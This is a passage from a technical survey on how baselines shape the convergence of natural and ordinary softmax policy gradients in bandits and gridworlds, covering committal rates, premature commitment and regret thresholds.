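When ε is between −1 and 0, the policy converges to the better action. Once that action's probability *p* drops below 1 + ε, pulling the worse arm raises the log-odds of the better one. With ε at −0.5, for example, this happens when *p* is below one half. Progress can still be very uneven. With the same ε and a step size of 1, a single pull of the worse arm at *p* = 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 49, and the policy has to climb back from a probability of practically zero. The proof shows that the policy still converges because each climb has some chance of being the last and the number of climbs is unlimited.

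When ε is between 0 and 1, the policy also converges to the better arm, and more smoothly. Pulling the worse arm always moves the policy toward the better one, and pulling the better arm does too once *p* is above ε.

When ε is 1 or more, sampling the better action always lowers its probability, even if the policy is nearly optimal. Chung and colleagues proved that the log-odds of the better action eventually exceed any given level, but not that they stay above it. So a run cannot settle on the worse action, but it may never settle on the better one.

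At every policy, perturbations of −1.5 and +1.5 give gradient estimates with the same mean and variance, yet some runs with −1.5 end permanently on the worse action and none with +1.5 do. This is the clearest counterexample, at least for the natural gradient, to Greensmith and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline by its variance alone. With a perturbation of exactly −1, some simulated runs seemed to get stuck near *p* = 0, but Chung and colleagues could not prove that they converge there.

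The threshold is 1 because the two rewards differ by 1. If they differ by Δ, the same algebra puts the thresholds at −Δ and +Δ. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its size relative to the difference between the rewards, and one that is harmless when the rewards differ widely can lead to premature commitment when they are nearly equal.

### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

The minimum-variance baseline itself was safe with two actions, but it is not safe in general. Theorem 1 shows that there is a three-armed bandit in which the natural gradient with this baseline converges to an inferior policy with positive probability, while a baseline with more variance leads to the best policy with probability one.

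The policy now starts uniform on the same bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The three arms have equal weight at first, so *b*\* is their average reward, 0.57. That is below 0.7, so pulling the middle arm makes it more likely. As the middle arm becomes more likely, its weight in *b*\* falls, and *b*\* moves towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. The middle arm's advantage therefore grows from 0.13 towards 0.2 during a streak of pulls of that arm. Each pull raises its preference by at least a fixed amount, so the infinite product from Proposition 1 again stays above zero. Chung and colleagues proved this both for the baseline that minimizes the variance of the ordinary gradient and for the one that minimizes the variance of the natural-gradient update.

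The baseline that succeeds is what they call a gap baseline, any number between the best reward and the second-best. With a baseline of 0.85, the best arm has an advantage of +0.15, the middle arm −0.15 and the worthless arm −0.85. Whichever arm the policy samples, the best arm becomes more likely. The best arm's probability therefore never drops below its starting value. Because the natural gradient divides by that probability, this limits the size of the arm's updates. A standard inequality for sums of bounded random steps then shows that the best arm's preference grows without limit, while the preferences for the other two arms never rise above their initial values.

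This happens even though the updates are noisier with a baseline of 0.85 than with *b*\*. At the uniform policy, the variance of the natural-gradient update is 1.01 with the former and 0.53 with the latter, using the version of each update in which the changes in preference sum to zero. Chung and colleagues concluded that the signs of the advantages matter more than the variance. A good baseline gives positive advantages to good behaviour and negative ones to everything else.

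The gap baseline is not a practical method, because setting it requires knowing the best and second-best rewards in advance, and anyone who knew them would have little need to train. It is used to separate variance from success.

Theorem 1 also shows only that the probability of failure is positive, not that it is large. From a uniform start, the probability of sampling the middle arm at every step is about 0.5 percent with a step size of 1, and less than one in 10⁸⁰ with the experiments' step size of 0.025. Runs can also settle on the middle arm without sampling it at every step, but *b*\* performed well from a uniform start, which suggests that such failures are rare there. The failures in the main experiment came from a start that steers the policy through the middle arm, which made a long streak on that arm much more likely.

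*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for the ordinary gradient. Each update draws one of two equally likely bandits. One has rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for its three arms, and the other has half those rewards. The policy starts with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent for the arms, and the step size is 10, which is very large. In the bandit with higher rewards, the minimum-variance baseline starts at 0.704, below the second-best arm's reward of 0.8, and the value baseline starts at 0.820, above it. Pulling the second-best arm in that bandit lowers the best arm's probability from 50 to 28 percent under the minimum-variance baseline, but raises it to 55 percent under the value baseline.

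Liu and colleagues then trained 20,000 runs with each baseline for 1,000 updates. Afterwards, 2.2 percent of the runs with the minimum-variance baseline still favoured the second-best arm, compared with none of the runs with the value baseline. Runs with either baseline converge to the best arm with probability one, so the baseline here determines how long a run can stay on an inferior policy, but not which policy it converges to.

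### Why the value baseline tends to be optimistic

Chung and colleagues explained the success of the value baseline, the usual choice in practice, with a formula that relates it to *b*\*:

value = *b*\* − Cov(*r*, ‖∇ log π‖²) / E[‖∇ log π‖²].

The covariance measures whether actions with high rewards also have long gradients. An action's gradient gets shorter as the action becomes more common, and training makes high-reward actions more common. The covariance therefore tends to become negative during training, which puts the value above *b*\* and makes it an optimistic baseline. In the two-action problem, where the value is *p* and *b*\* is 1 − *p*, the value baseline is optimistic whenever the policy picks the better action more than half the time.

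This explanation is weakest at the beginning of training, when exploration matters most for a poor policy. At the start of the three-armed experiment, the value baseline was 0.09 and *b*\* was 0.98. At that point it was the lowest of the four baselines, below even the version of *b*\* that Chung and colleagues had deliberately reduced. All fifteen runs with the value baseline still reached the best arm, which its level relative to *b*\* cannot explain.

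One reason is that the value baseline rises as the policy improves. As the policy shifts to the middle arm, the policy's average reward approaches 0.7, so the middle arm's advantage shrinks towards zero. Under *b*\*, the same arm can keep a large advantage. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* later proved that the natural gradient with a value baseline converges to the best policy, and attributed the convergence to less aggressive updates.

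### Tests in gridworlds

The proofs apply to bandits, so Chung and colleagues tested multi-step tasks by experiment. Their main example is a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distant goal is worth about 0.87 from the start and the 0.6 goal about 0.54. The best policy is therefore to skip the nearby goals and go to the distant one, but a policy that commits early is likely to have found only the nearby goals.

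Chung and colleagues again used the natural gradient and shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by the same amount in every square, averaging 50 runs per setting. They tracked the returns and the entropy of both the agent's choices and the squares it visited. With lower baselines, the entropy of the choices usually fell faster and the returns were often worse. With the baseline lowered by 1, the returns were zero because the agent had settled on a way of moving that reached no goal within the time limit. An offset of 1 is larger than the discounted value of the best goal, so almost any move counts as a success, even one that doesn't lead to a goal.

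Higher baselines gave higher returns and kept the entropy higher, but even these returns levelled off below the optimum, much as Proposition 2 allows when the perturbation is large. In a smaller grid, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, policies trained with lower baselines converged faster but sometimes to the near goal. Chung and colleagues noted that a very high baseline adds enough variance to hurt performance.

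These experiments differ from practical training in two ways. The policy had a separate parameter for every action in every square, so learning in one square could not directly change behaviour in another the way it can in a neural network. In the main experiment, Chung and colleagues also computed the exact long-run value of each action from a complete model of the grid, whereas a practical algorithm has to estimate it from sampled returns or with a critic. They conjectured that the same effects would appear in complex tasks, where first attempts are usually poor and a low baseline would reinforce them.

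The ordinary gradient gave less consistent results in the four rooms. Raising and lowering the minimum-variance baseline by the same amount made little difference. Chung and colleagues suspected that their offsets were out of proportion to the unperturbed advantages, which ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1 even within a single episode. When they scaled the offsets to the advantages in each square, the higher baselines kept the entropy higher, but the returns were lower. When they used whole-episode REINFORCE updates with constant baselines, runs with lower baselines again tended to get stuck on inferior policies. They wrote that the differences between the ordinary and the natural gradient "are not fully understood", and suggested that the size of the updates and the properties of the task may both contribute.

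## The view that the baseline works by slowing commitment

Chung and colleagues showed that baselines with equal variance can lead to different policies, but their proofs covered only small bandits and particular baselines. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), Mei, Dai and colleagues proposed a more general criterion based on how fast a policy commits to an action it keeps sampling. Some of them then worked with Chung and Thomas on *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, which applied the criterion to the value baseline. On this account, the baseline helps because it slows the natural policy gradient's commitment enough that no run can repeat one bad action forever.

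### The committal rate

Training is hard to analyse because the policy determines the samples and the samples change the policy. Mei and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. Suppose that the policy happens to sample action *a* at every step and the algorithm updates as usual. If rewards contain no noise, the probability of all other actions together, 1 − πₜ(*a*), then follows a fixed course. The committal rate measures how fast it shrinks:

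κ(*a*) = the supremum of all α ≥ 0 for which *t*^α × (1 − πₜ(*a*)) stays bounded as *t* grows.

If the other actions' probability shrinks like 1/*t*², the rate is 2. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite, because exponential decay is eventually faster than 1/*t*ᵏ for every *k*. If it does not shrink, the rate is 0. The same algorithm can have a high rate on one action and a low rate on another.

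Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every inferior action.

### Why the boundary is at 1/*t*

Write *u*ₜ for the probability of all other actions at step *t*, given that the policy has sampled only *a* so far. The probability that the streak never ends is the infinite product (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂)(1 − *u*₃)…, and two inequalities determine whether it is zero:

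1. Since log(1 − *u*) ≤ −*u*, the first *T* factors multiply to at most exp(−(*u*₁ + … + *u*_T)). If the *u*ₜ have an infinite sum, the product is zero.
2. Since log(1 − *u*) ≥ −2*u* whenever *u* is at most ½, the factors from that point on multiply to at least exp(−2 × the sum of the remaining *u*ₜ). If the sum is finite, the product is above zero.

The sum of 1/*t* is infinite, while the sum of 1/*t*^(1+ε) is finite for any positive ε. For example, if *u*ₜ is 1/(*t* + 1), the product of the first *T* factors is 1/(*T* + 1). One run in 1,001 gets through 1,000 steps without trying another action, but every run eventually tries one. If *u*ₜ is 1/(*t* + 1)², the product tends to ½, so half of all runs never try another action.

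A committal rate of 1 does not by itself rule out an endless streak, because that depends on whether the sum of *u*ₜ is finite. Both 1/(*t* log *t*) and 1/(*t* (log *t*)²) have a committal rate of exactly 1, but only the second has a finite sum. The analysis of the value baseline uses a stronger fact, that *u*ₜ shrinks no faster than a constant times 1/*t*.

### The natural gradient with and without a value baseline

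If there is no baseline and all rewards are positive, the preference for *a* rises at least linearly during a streak, much as in the two-action proof by Chung and colleagues. As a result, *u*ₜ falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite for every action. Mei and colleagues extended the result to any number of actions, showing that the policy has a positive probability of converging to each one, however bad.

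With a value baseline, the advantage of *a* is

*r*(*a*) − Σ π(*k*) *r*(*k*) = Σ π(*k*) (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*k*)),

where the second sum runs over the actions other than *a*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is at most 1 − π(*a*). So as the policy becomes deterministic, its average reward approaches the reward of the dominant action, and the advantage of that action shrinks towards zero along with *u*ₜ.

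This slows commitment in two ways. The change in preference is at most proportional to *u*ₜ, and the effect of a given change on the probability is also proportional to *u*ₜ. One pull therefore reduces *u*ₜ by at most a constant times *u*ₜ². This means 1/*u*ₜ grows by at most a constant per pull, so *u*ₜ cannot shrink faster than 1/*t*.

The difference is large even in short streaks. Take the earlier three-armed bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and let the policy start uniform with a step size of 1. If the policy keeps pulling the middle arm, the other two arms together have these probabilities:

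| Pulls of the middle arm so far | No baseline | Value baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 57% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 27% |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.5% |

Without a baseline, about 22 percent of runs pull the middle arm at every step forever. With the value baseline, only 0.3 percent of runs start by pulling it ten times in a row, and the probability that a run keeps pulling it forever is zero.

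### Vicious and virtuous circles

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* describes committal behaviour without a baseline as a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating, in which the algorithm gets less and less of the evidence that would correct it.

The value baseline replaces this with a "virtuous circle". A run can still have bad luck, or start from a policy that strongly favours an inferior action, but the updates strengthen that action so slowly that the policy eventually samples another action. Suppose the run in the table has pulled the middle arm 100 times, the best arm's probability is 2.3 percent, and the run then pulls the best arm. The natural gradient divides the best arm's advantage of 0.31 by that probability, and a single update raises the probability above 99.9 percent. The average reward is then close to 1, so the middle arm has a negative advantage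 and each further pull makes it less likely.

A pull of the worthless arm would also help, though less directly, by practically eliminating that arm. With only the middle and best arms left, the policy's average reward would be above 0.7, so each pull of the middle arm would then lower that arm's probability.

The committal rate also accounts for results from the previous section. In the same bandit, again from a uniform start, the natural gradient behaves as follows during a long streak on the middle arm:

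| Baseline | Advantage of the middle arm during the streak | Committal rate on the middle arm | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 0.7 | Infinite | Some runs stay on an inferior arm |
| Minimum-variance | Rises towards 0.2 | Infinite | Some runs stay on an inferior arm |
| Value | Shrinks towards 0 | 1 | Every run reaches the best arm |
| Fixed at 0.85 | Stays at −0.15 | 0 | Every run reaches the best arm |
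| Fixed at 1.2 | Stays at −0.5 | 0 | No run settles on any arm |

"Every run" here means with probability one. The minimum-variance baseline fails because it leaves the middle arm with an advantage that does not fade, and even a small constant advantage makes the policy commit to an arm exponentially fast.

The last row shows that slow commitment is not enough for convergence. When the baseline exceeds the best reward, every action loses probability whenever the policy samples it, and Mei and colleagues describe the policy as "wandering" indefinitely. An algorithm that never updates also has a committal rate of 0. A rate of at most 1 is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* calls control of the updates' aggressiveness "both necessary and sufficient" for convergence, which cannot be true of the committal rate in general. If *u*ₜ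 shrinks no faster than 1/*t*, that guarantees only that every streak on one action ends, and showing that the policy reaches the best one takes a further argument.

### From ending streaks to reaching the best policy

For noise-free rewards, the further argument starts from the fact that an update with the value baseline never lowers the policy's average reward, because sampling an above-average action makes it more likely and sampling a below-average one makes it less likely. Without a baseline, sampling a below-average action with a positive reward makes that action more likely, which lowers the average reward.

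The average reward therefore keeps rising or stays level, and since it cannot exceed the best reward, it must converge. Let *d* be the gap between the best reward and the policy's average reward, π(*a*\*) the probability of the best action, and α the step size. The expected improvement in one step is at least

α/(1 + α) × π(*a*\*) × *d*².

If the best action's probability stays above some positive level, the gap shrinks by at least a constant times its own square at each step, so it falls like 1/*t*. The harder part of the proof is showing that this probability stays above a positive level in every run. This part is proved by contradiction. If a run approached an inferior policy, it would keep sampling better actions, and the resulting updates would move it away from that policy.

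The theorem for bandits also allows noisy rewards within a fixed range. Under its conditions, the natural gradient with a value baseline converges to the best policy with probability one from any starting policy, and the expected gap after *t* steps is at most a constant divided by *t*. The constant contains the inverse of the average, across runs, of the square of the best action's lowest probability during a run, so a bad start can make it very large.

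A rate of 1/*t* is much slower than the exponential rate of the exact natural gradient. Mei and colleagues studied algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one inferior action, and for which repeatedly sampling the best action is the surest way to make it likely. They proved that such an algorithm cannot both be certain to reach the best policy and have a chance of converging faster than 1/*t*. The fixed baseline of 0.85 avoids this trade-off because its committal rate is infinite on the best action and 0 on the others, but it requires knowing the rewards in advance.

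A developer can also get around the trade-off by accepting some failures and training several times. If 30 percent of fast runs fail, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about six in a million, and the developer can keep the best one. Mei and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off explains why the results of practical algorithms such as PPO vary so much with the random seed. This explanation is plausible, but the variation is only indirect evidence for their theory, since PPO usually subtracts a learned baseline and clips its updates, and their proof of failure concerns a natural gradient with neither.

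### Why variance does not explain the difference

The variance of the natural gradient estimate has no upper limit with or without the value baseline. The average squared length of the estimate without a baseline is

Σ *r*(*a*)² / π(*a*),

and with the value baseline *V* it is

Σ (*r*(*a*) − *V*)² / π(*a*)

plus terms that stay bounded. As the policy becomes deterministic, some π(*a*) approaches zero and both sums grow without limit. In the three-armed bandit, suppose the middle arm has a probability of 99 percent and the other two share the rest equally. The variance is then 199 without a baseline and 115 with the value baseline. At 99.99 percent, it is about 20,000 and 11,600. The value baseline removes about two fifths of the variance in both cases, and what remains is still far too large for a convergence proof that assumes bounded noise. Yet one algorithm is certain to reach the best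 arm and the other is not.

This comparison holds the policy fixed. Over a streak, the variance grows much faster without a baseline, exponentially rather than roughly linearly, because the other arms' probabilities fall faster. That difference is a consequence of fast commitment, though someone who favours the variance explanation could point to it. The equal-variance experiments by Chung and colleagues are better evidence against the variance explanation.

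A remedy that leaves the baseline unchanged further supports the account. *Coordinate Ascent for Off-Policy RL with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2022) addresses premature commitment with a variable step size. Once an action with a positive advantage is likely, each update raises its preference by ζ log((*n* + 1)/*n*), where ζ is a constant and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has sampled that action. These increases sum to ζ log *n*, so the probability of the other actions shrinks like 1/*n*^ζ, which is no faster than the 1/*t* boundary allows if ζ is at most 1. The step size therefore controls how quickly the policy commits, although the baseline still determines the sign of the advantage.

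### Multi-step tasks

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends the convergence theorem to tasks with finitely many situations and actions. At each iteration, the algorithm samples a situation in proportion to how often the current policy visits it, samples an action there, and applies the natural-gradient update with the situation's value as the baseline. With any constant step size, training again converges to the best policy with probability one, at a rate of 1/*t*.

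The theorem has three demanding assumptions. The policy has a separate parameter for every action in every situation, as in the gridworlds of Chung and colleagues. The algorithm uses the exact long-run values of the sampled action and the situation, so there is no noise in the returns. Training episodes can start in any situation with positive probability, so the baseline only has to keep the policy trying different actions. A policy that always starts in the same place might never reach some situations, and the theorem doesn't show whether a value baseline would help it find them.

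The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. The bound on the gap grows with the number of situations and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor. That term is 10,000 when γ is 0.9 and 100 million when γ is 0.99.

### How long an escape can take

Simulations in the same paper confirm that runs can escape from a bad start, but escape can take a long time. The first simulation used a bandit with 20 actions, in which the best two had average rewards of 0.97 and 0.95. Rewards were very noisy, with the best action giving a reward of either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability. The policy began with a probability of 88.65 percent on the second-best action and 0.6 percent on each of the others. Its average reward quickly rose to about 0.95 and stayed there for about 8 million iterations before the policy moved to the best action.

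Much of this delay comes from the step size that the theorem requires for noisy rewards. That step size is proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the distance between that action's true average reward and the policy's average reward. When the policy's average reward is about 0.95 and the best action's probability is 0.6 percent, the best action's preference rises by an average of only about 0.0000001 per iteration, so the delay should last several million iterations.

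The second simulation used a tree-shaped task with 85 situations and four actions in each, with rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. In every situation, the best action started with a probability of 7 percent and the others with 31 percent each. Although the rewards were noise-free, the run spent about 7 million iterations on a plateau. The policy learned the best actions in the last layer of the tree first, then took several million iterations to learn them in the middle layers. Meanwhile, the best action at the root became so unlikely that the policy hardly ever sampled it.

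Both runs would count as successes under a theorem about infinitely many steps. But a developer who stopped either run after 5 million iterations would have a suboptimal policy, just as if the run had been permanently stuck.

### When the true value is unknown

The theorem's value baseline is the exact average reward of the current policy, which is unknown in practice. Computing the step size for noisy rewards requires both that average and the sampled action's true average reward. An algorithm with access to all these averages could simply choose the best action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, by some of the same researchers, later called the baseline "unrealistic".

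That step size also changes the algorithm, because it is proportional to π(*a*) and so cancels the division by π(*a*) that distinguishes the natural gradient. The average update to each preference then equals the corresponding entry of the ordinary softmax gradient, multiplied by a constant and by the distance between the action's reward and the policy's average reward. Since the parameter changes are bounded, the noisy-reward theorem is weak evidence that convergence is possible despite unbounded variance. The noise-free results with a constant step size are more relevant to that claim.

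Errors in the baseline could affect whether the policy settles on an action. Suppose a critic always underestimates the value by 0.05. During a streak, the dominant action's advantage then approaches 0.05 instead of zero, its preference rises linearly, and the committal rate is infinite again. If the critic always overestimates by 0.05, even the best action loses probability once it dominates, so the policy cannot settle on it. By contrast, when rewards are noise-free, a running average that gives recent rewards a fixed weight approaches the dominant action's reward exponentially fast during a streak. The total rise in that action's preference is then finite, so the streak must end, but this does not prove that the run reaches the best policy.

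*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* left estimated baselines as an open question. Later work gives guarantees with estimated values for policy mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the natural gradient for softmax policies. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) reports that for on-policy natural actor-critic methods, which combine the natural gradient with a learned critic, the best known number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε³. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) reduces this to roughly 1/ε² for a mirror-descent method, under weaker assumptions about exploration than earlier work. But these methods mostly avoid the problem of estimated baselines, because they evaluate the current policy from many samples before changing it, and an update that uses estimated values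 for all actions does not depend on a baseline, since adding a constant to every preference leaves a softmax policy unchanged.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, address the original question more directly by studying the ordinary softmax gradient, whose committal rate is 1 even without a baseline. They allow any baseline computed from past data, as long as it does not depend on the current action or reward. They proved that a run from a uniform start reaches the best arm with probability one if the step size is small enough relative to the gap between the best two arms, the number of arms and the typical size of the advantages. The total reward lost grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The baseline need not estimate the value accurately, because it affects these conditions only through the size of the advantages.

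## The view that the baseline changes the path but not the final policy

The failures described so far mostly concern the natural policy gradient. For the ordinary softmax gradient, several theorems suggest that a run eventually reaches the best action under a wide range of baselines. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proved that this happens even without a baseline. According to the paper, adding one "provides constant improvements", meaning better constants in the guarantees. On this view, a baseline affects how long training takes and which policies it passes through, but not the final policy. The main objection is that a real run may stop long before it gets near the limit.

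### Why small constant steps are enough

The earlier bound on a single step subtracts a penalty for noise from a progress term proportional to the squared length of the expected gradient. As a policy becomes nearly deterministic, the expected gradient and the progress term both shrink towards zero. If the penalty stayed the same, it would eventually exceed the progress term, which is why older proofs let the step size shrink during training.

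*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* showed that the penalty shrinks too. Let *G* be the length of the expected gradient, *K* the number of actions, *R* the largest possible size of a reward and Δ the smallest difference between any two actions' average rewards. The curvature is at most 3*G*, and the average squared length of a sampled gradient is at most

8 *R*³ *K*^(3/2) *G* / Δ².

The penalty depends on the product of the two, which is proportional to *G*², as is the progress. A constant step size of Δ²/(40 *K*^(3/2) *R*³) is therefore small enough for the policy to improve on average at every step. A further argument shows that the run cannot settle on an inferior action.

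The permitted step sizes are tiny. For the earlier three-armed bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the formula gives about 0.0004. Chung and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 for the ordinary gradient on that bandit, more than a thousand times as large.

The paper also derives that the expected gap to the best reward shrinks like 1/*t*. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found that this derivation treats two related quantities as independent, and they could repair it only for problems with two actions. The proof that runs eventually reach the best action does not assume this independence.

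### Why the limit is the same for large steps

*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the restriction on the step size. It proves that the ordinary gradient without a baseline converges to the best action with probability one at any constant step size, provided that rewards stay within a fixed range and no two actions have the same average reward. With large steps, an update can make the policy worse even on average, so the proof tracks how often a run samples each action instead of relying on steady improvement.

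The first part shows that no run can sample a single action forever. Suppose a run samples only action *i* from some point on.

1. With probability one, a run samples an action infinitely often exactly when that action's probabilities, added up over all steps, have an infinite sum. The probabilities of the other actions must therefore have a finite sum.
2. A pull of *i* changes the preference for *i* by at most the step size times *R* × (1 − π(*i*)), and the preference for any other action *k* by at most the step size times *R* × π(*k*). By the first step, these changes have a finite sum, so every preference stays within finite bounds.
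3. If all preferences are bounded, every action's probability stays above some positive level. Those probabilities have an infinite sum, so the run samples every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

A larger step size increases the sums in the second step but cannot make them infinite. The natural gradient update lacks the factor 1 − π(*i*), so the preferences can grow without limit while the run keeps repeating one action.

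The second part of the proof rules out the possibility that a run alternates forever between several inferior actions. It starts with the worst action that the run samples infinitely often. The policy's average reward eventually exceeds that action's reward, so the action's preference tends to fall and cannot rise above some finite level. If the run sampled the best action only finitely often, the best action's preference would also stay bounded, so the worst action could not become more than a fixed number of times as likely as the best one. But an action that a run samples infinitely often must at times become arbitrarily more likely than one it stops sampling. The run therefore keeps sampling the best action, and the inferior actions become negligible one at a time, starting with the worst. Once the worst is negligible, the average reward exceeds the next worst action's reward, and that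 action's preference falls in turn.

### Which baselines and tasks the theorem covers

*Small steps no more* analyses an algorithm without a baseline, but we can infer the same result for every constant baseline. Subtracting the same number from all rewards gives another bandit with bounded rewards, the same best action and no new ties. The theorem allows rewards of either sign, so it applies to the shifted bandit at any step size. In the three-armed bandit, for example, a fixed baseline of 1.2 prevents the natural gradient from settling on any arm, but the ordinary gradient still reaches the best arm.

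The inference does not extend to baselines that change during training, such as a value baseline or a running average. The argument against endless repetition should still work for them, because it relies only on the advantage being bounded, but the rest of the proof would need checking. The evidence is better for small steps, where *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* extends its analysis to baselines that may change but do not depend on the sampled action, and Jia and Ouyang allow any baseline computed from past data.

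Ties between actions are another gap. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result holds without the no-ties condition but leaves the proof open. In a continuous-time model with small steps, Jia and Ouyang require only that the best action be unique, so inferior actions may tie. If two actions tie for best, even a complete convergence theorem would not settle whether the baseline matters, because two baselines could lead to different, equally good actions.

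The theorem also covers only bandits in which each action has its own preference. When actions share weights, as in a neural network, the steps above no longer bound how far each probability can move. *Small steps no more* lists multi-step tasks and policies with shared parameters as future work.

### Convergence with any bounded baseline

Chung and colleagues have two positive results that cover changing baselines. Their Proposition 4, the earlier convergence result for the ordinary gradient with two actions and suitably shrinking step sizes, allows noisy rewards and any bounded baseline. The policy converges in probability, meaning the chance that it is more than a given distance from the best policy shrinks to zero.

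The baseline can change the size of the noise in each update but not the policy that training converges to. Each update is at most a constant times the current step size, so the noise accumulated over the whole run has finite variance, while the average log-odds of the better action grow without bound. Chung and colleagues warned that in their experiments, runs with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse action for a long time.

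Proposition 3 shows that even the natural gradient can tolerate any bounded baseline if the samples come from a separate behaviour policy that keeps trying every action. Let ε_t be the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action at step *t*. With importance sampling, bounded rewards and a unique best action, the trained policy converges in probability to the best action if

*t* × ε_t² → ∞.

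The lowest probability may therefore shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√*t*. The half-random behaviour policy from the earlier example easily satisfies this condition because it gives each of the three arms a probability of at least 1/6 at every step.

The condition comes from comparing the best action's lead in preference with the accumulated noise. Importance sampling divides by the behaviour policy's probability instead of π(*a*), so the preference for action *a* changes on average by the step size times *r*(*a*) − *b*. On average, the baseline shifts all preferences equally, and an equal shift leaves a softmax policy unchanged. After *t* steps, the best action's lead over another action is proportional to *t*, while the noise is at most of order √*t*/ε_t. The lead outgrows the noise if *t*ε_t² grows without limit.

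On-policy training with the natural gradient can break the condition, because *t*ε_t² goes to zero during the unlucky streaks described earlier.

Sampling from a separate policy reduces variance only in some regions. Chung and colleagues found that mixing in uniform choices lowers variance near deterministic policies, where runs get stuck, but raises it when the current policy is already close to uniform. They argue that convergence depends mainly on the regions near deterministic policies.

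This remedy takes many steps when there are many actions. With *K* actions, ε_t can never exceed 1/*K*, so *t*ε_t² cannot reach 1 before step *K*². For a million actions, that is a trillion steps. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, there are far more than a million possible actions.

### How far away the limit can be

*Small steps no more* includes a simulation in which some runs do not reach the limit. It uses a four-action bandit with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy starts uniform and is trained without a baseline. The researchers did ten runs of a million steps each for each of four step sizes.

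| Step size | Runs still far from the best action after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

Even the smallest of these steps is more than ten thousand times the largest step allowed by the earlier small-step theorem for this bandit. With large steps, the runs that found the best action came much closer to choosing it every time, but the risk of a very long delay was higher.

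A run can get stuck after a single update. Suppose the step size is 1,000 and the first pull is of the second-best action, which returns its average reward of 0.05. That action's preference rises by 37.5 and each of the others falls by 12.5, a difference of 50. The other three actions then have a combined probability of about 6 in 10²², so the run has practically no chance of trying one of them within a million steps. The theorem guarantees that the run will eventually try one, but not within any useful time.

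Progress can be slow without large steps. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that some problems have a plateau whose length is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. Halving that probability can therefore double the number of steps before the policy improves noticeably.

### The threshold near the reward gap

Baudry and colleagues measured finite runs by their regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. A rule can converge to the best action and still have high regret. Their example tries each action once and then usually repeats the one with the best average so far, exploring at random with probability 1/(*t* log *t*) at step *t*. It converges to the best action with probability one, but its expected regret after *T* steps is at least of order *T*/log *T*, which is nearly as bad as that of a rule that never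 learns.

For two actions with a reward gap of Δ, the ordinary gradient loses Δ(1 − *p*) on average in a step, where *p* is the probability of the better action. Baudry and colleagues split the second factor in two:

1 − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)².

The first part, which they call the post-convergence term, is proportional to the expected gradient. Its sum over a run is therefore proportional to the average total rise in the better action's preference. That rise grows at most logarithmically with the length of the run, for any step size.

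The second part produces a quantity called the failure regret. This part is 0.0001 when the better action has a 99 percent probability and 0.98 when it has a 1 percent probability, so it mostly counts the steps that runs spend on the wrong action. Whether total regret stays logarithmic depends on this part.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the step-size boundary is close to the gap Δ. Regret is logarithmic on every two-action problem with that gap if the step size is slightly below Δ, but it grows as a power of *T* on some of them if the step size is slightly above Δ.

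Their hard problem has one action that pays +1 or −1, averaging Δ, and another that always pays 0. The second action never changes the policy, so only the better action's own luck matters. With a gap of 0.1, the boundary is at a step size of

½ × log((1 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.1)) ≈ 0.1003.

For a step size of 0.5, the exponent is 1 − 0.1003/0.5, or about 0.8, so regret grows at least about as fast as *T*^0.8. At that rate, a run ten times as long loses about 6.3 times as much reward.

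The failures come from unlucky rewards early in a run. When the better action is already unlikely, each reward of −1 lowers its log-odds by about 1 at this step size. About a hundred pulls of that action that average −0.1 instead of +0.1 are enough to push its probability below 1 in 40,000, and a run of 20,000 steps will then probably never try it again. The required number of pulls grows only with log *T*, so the failure probability falls slowly as runs get longer.

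With a step size of 0.05, by contrast, the bound on regret after 20,000 steps is about 81, compared with 1,000 for choosing at random. Making the run ten times as long adds only about 23 to the bound.

Baudry and colleagues tested these predictions with 10,000 runs at each of four step sizes. Both actions paid +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. The table gives the share of runs that did worse than choosing at random:

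| Steps | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.2 | Step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
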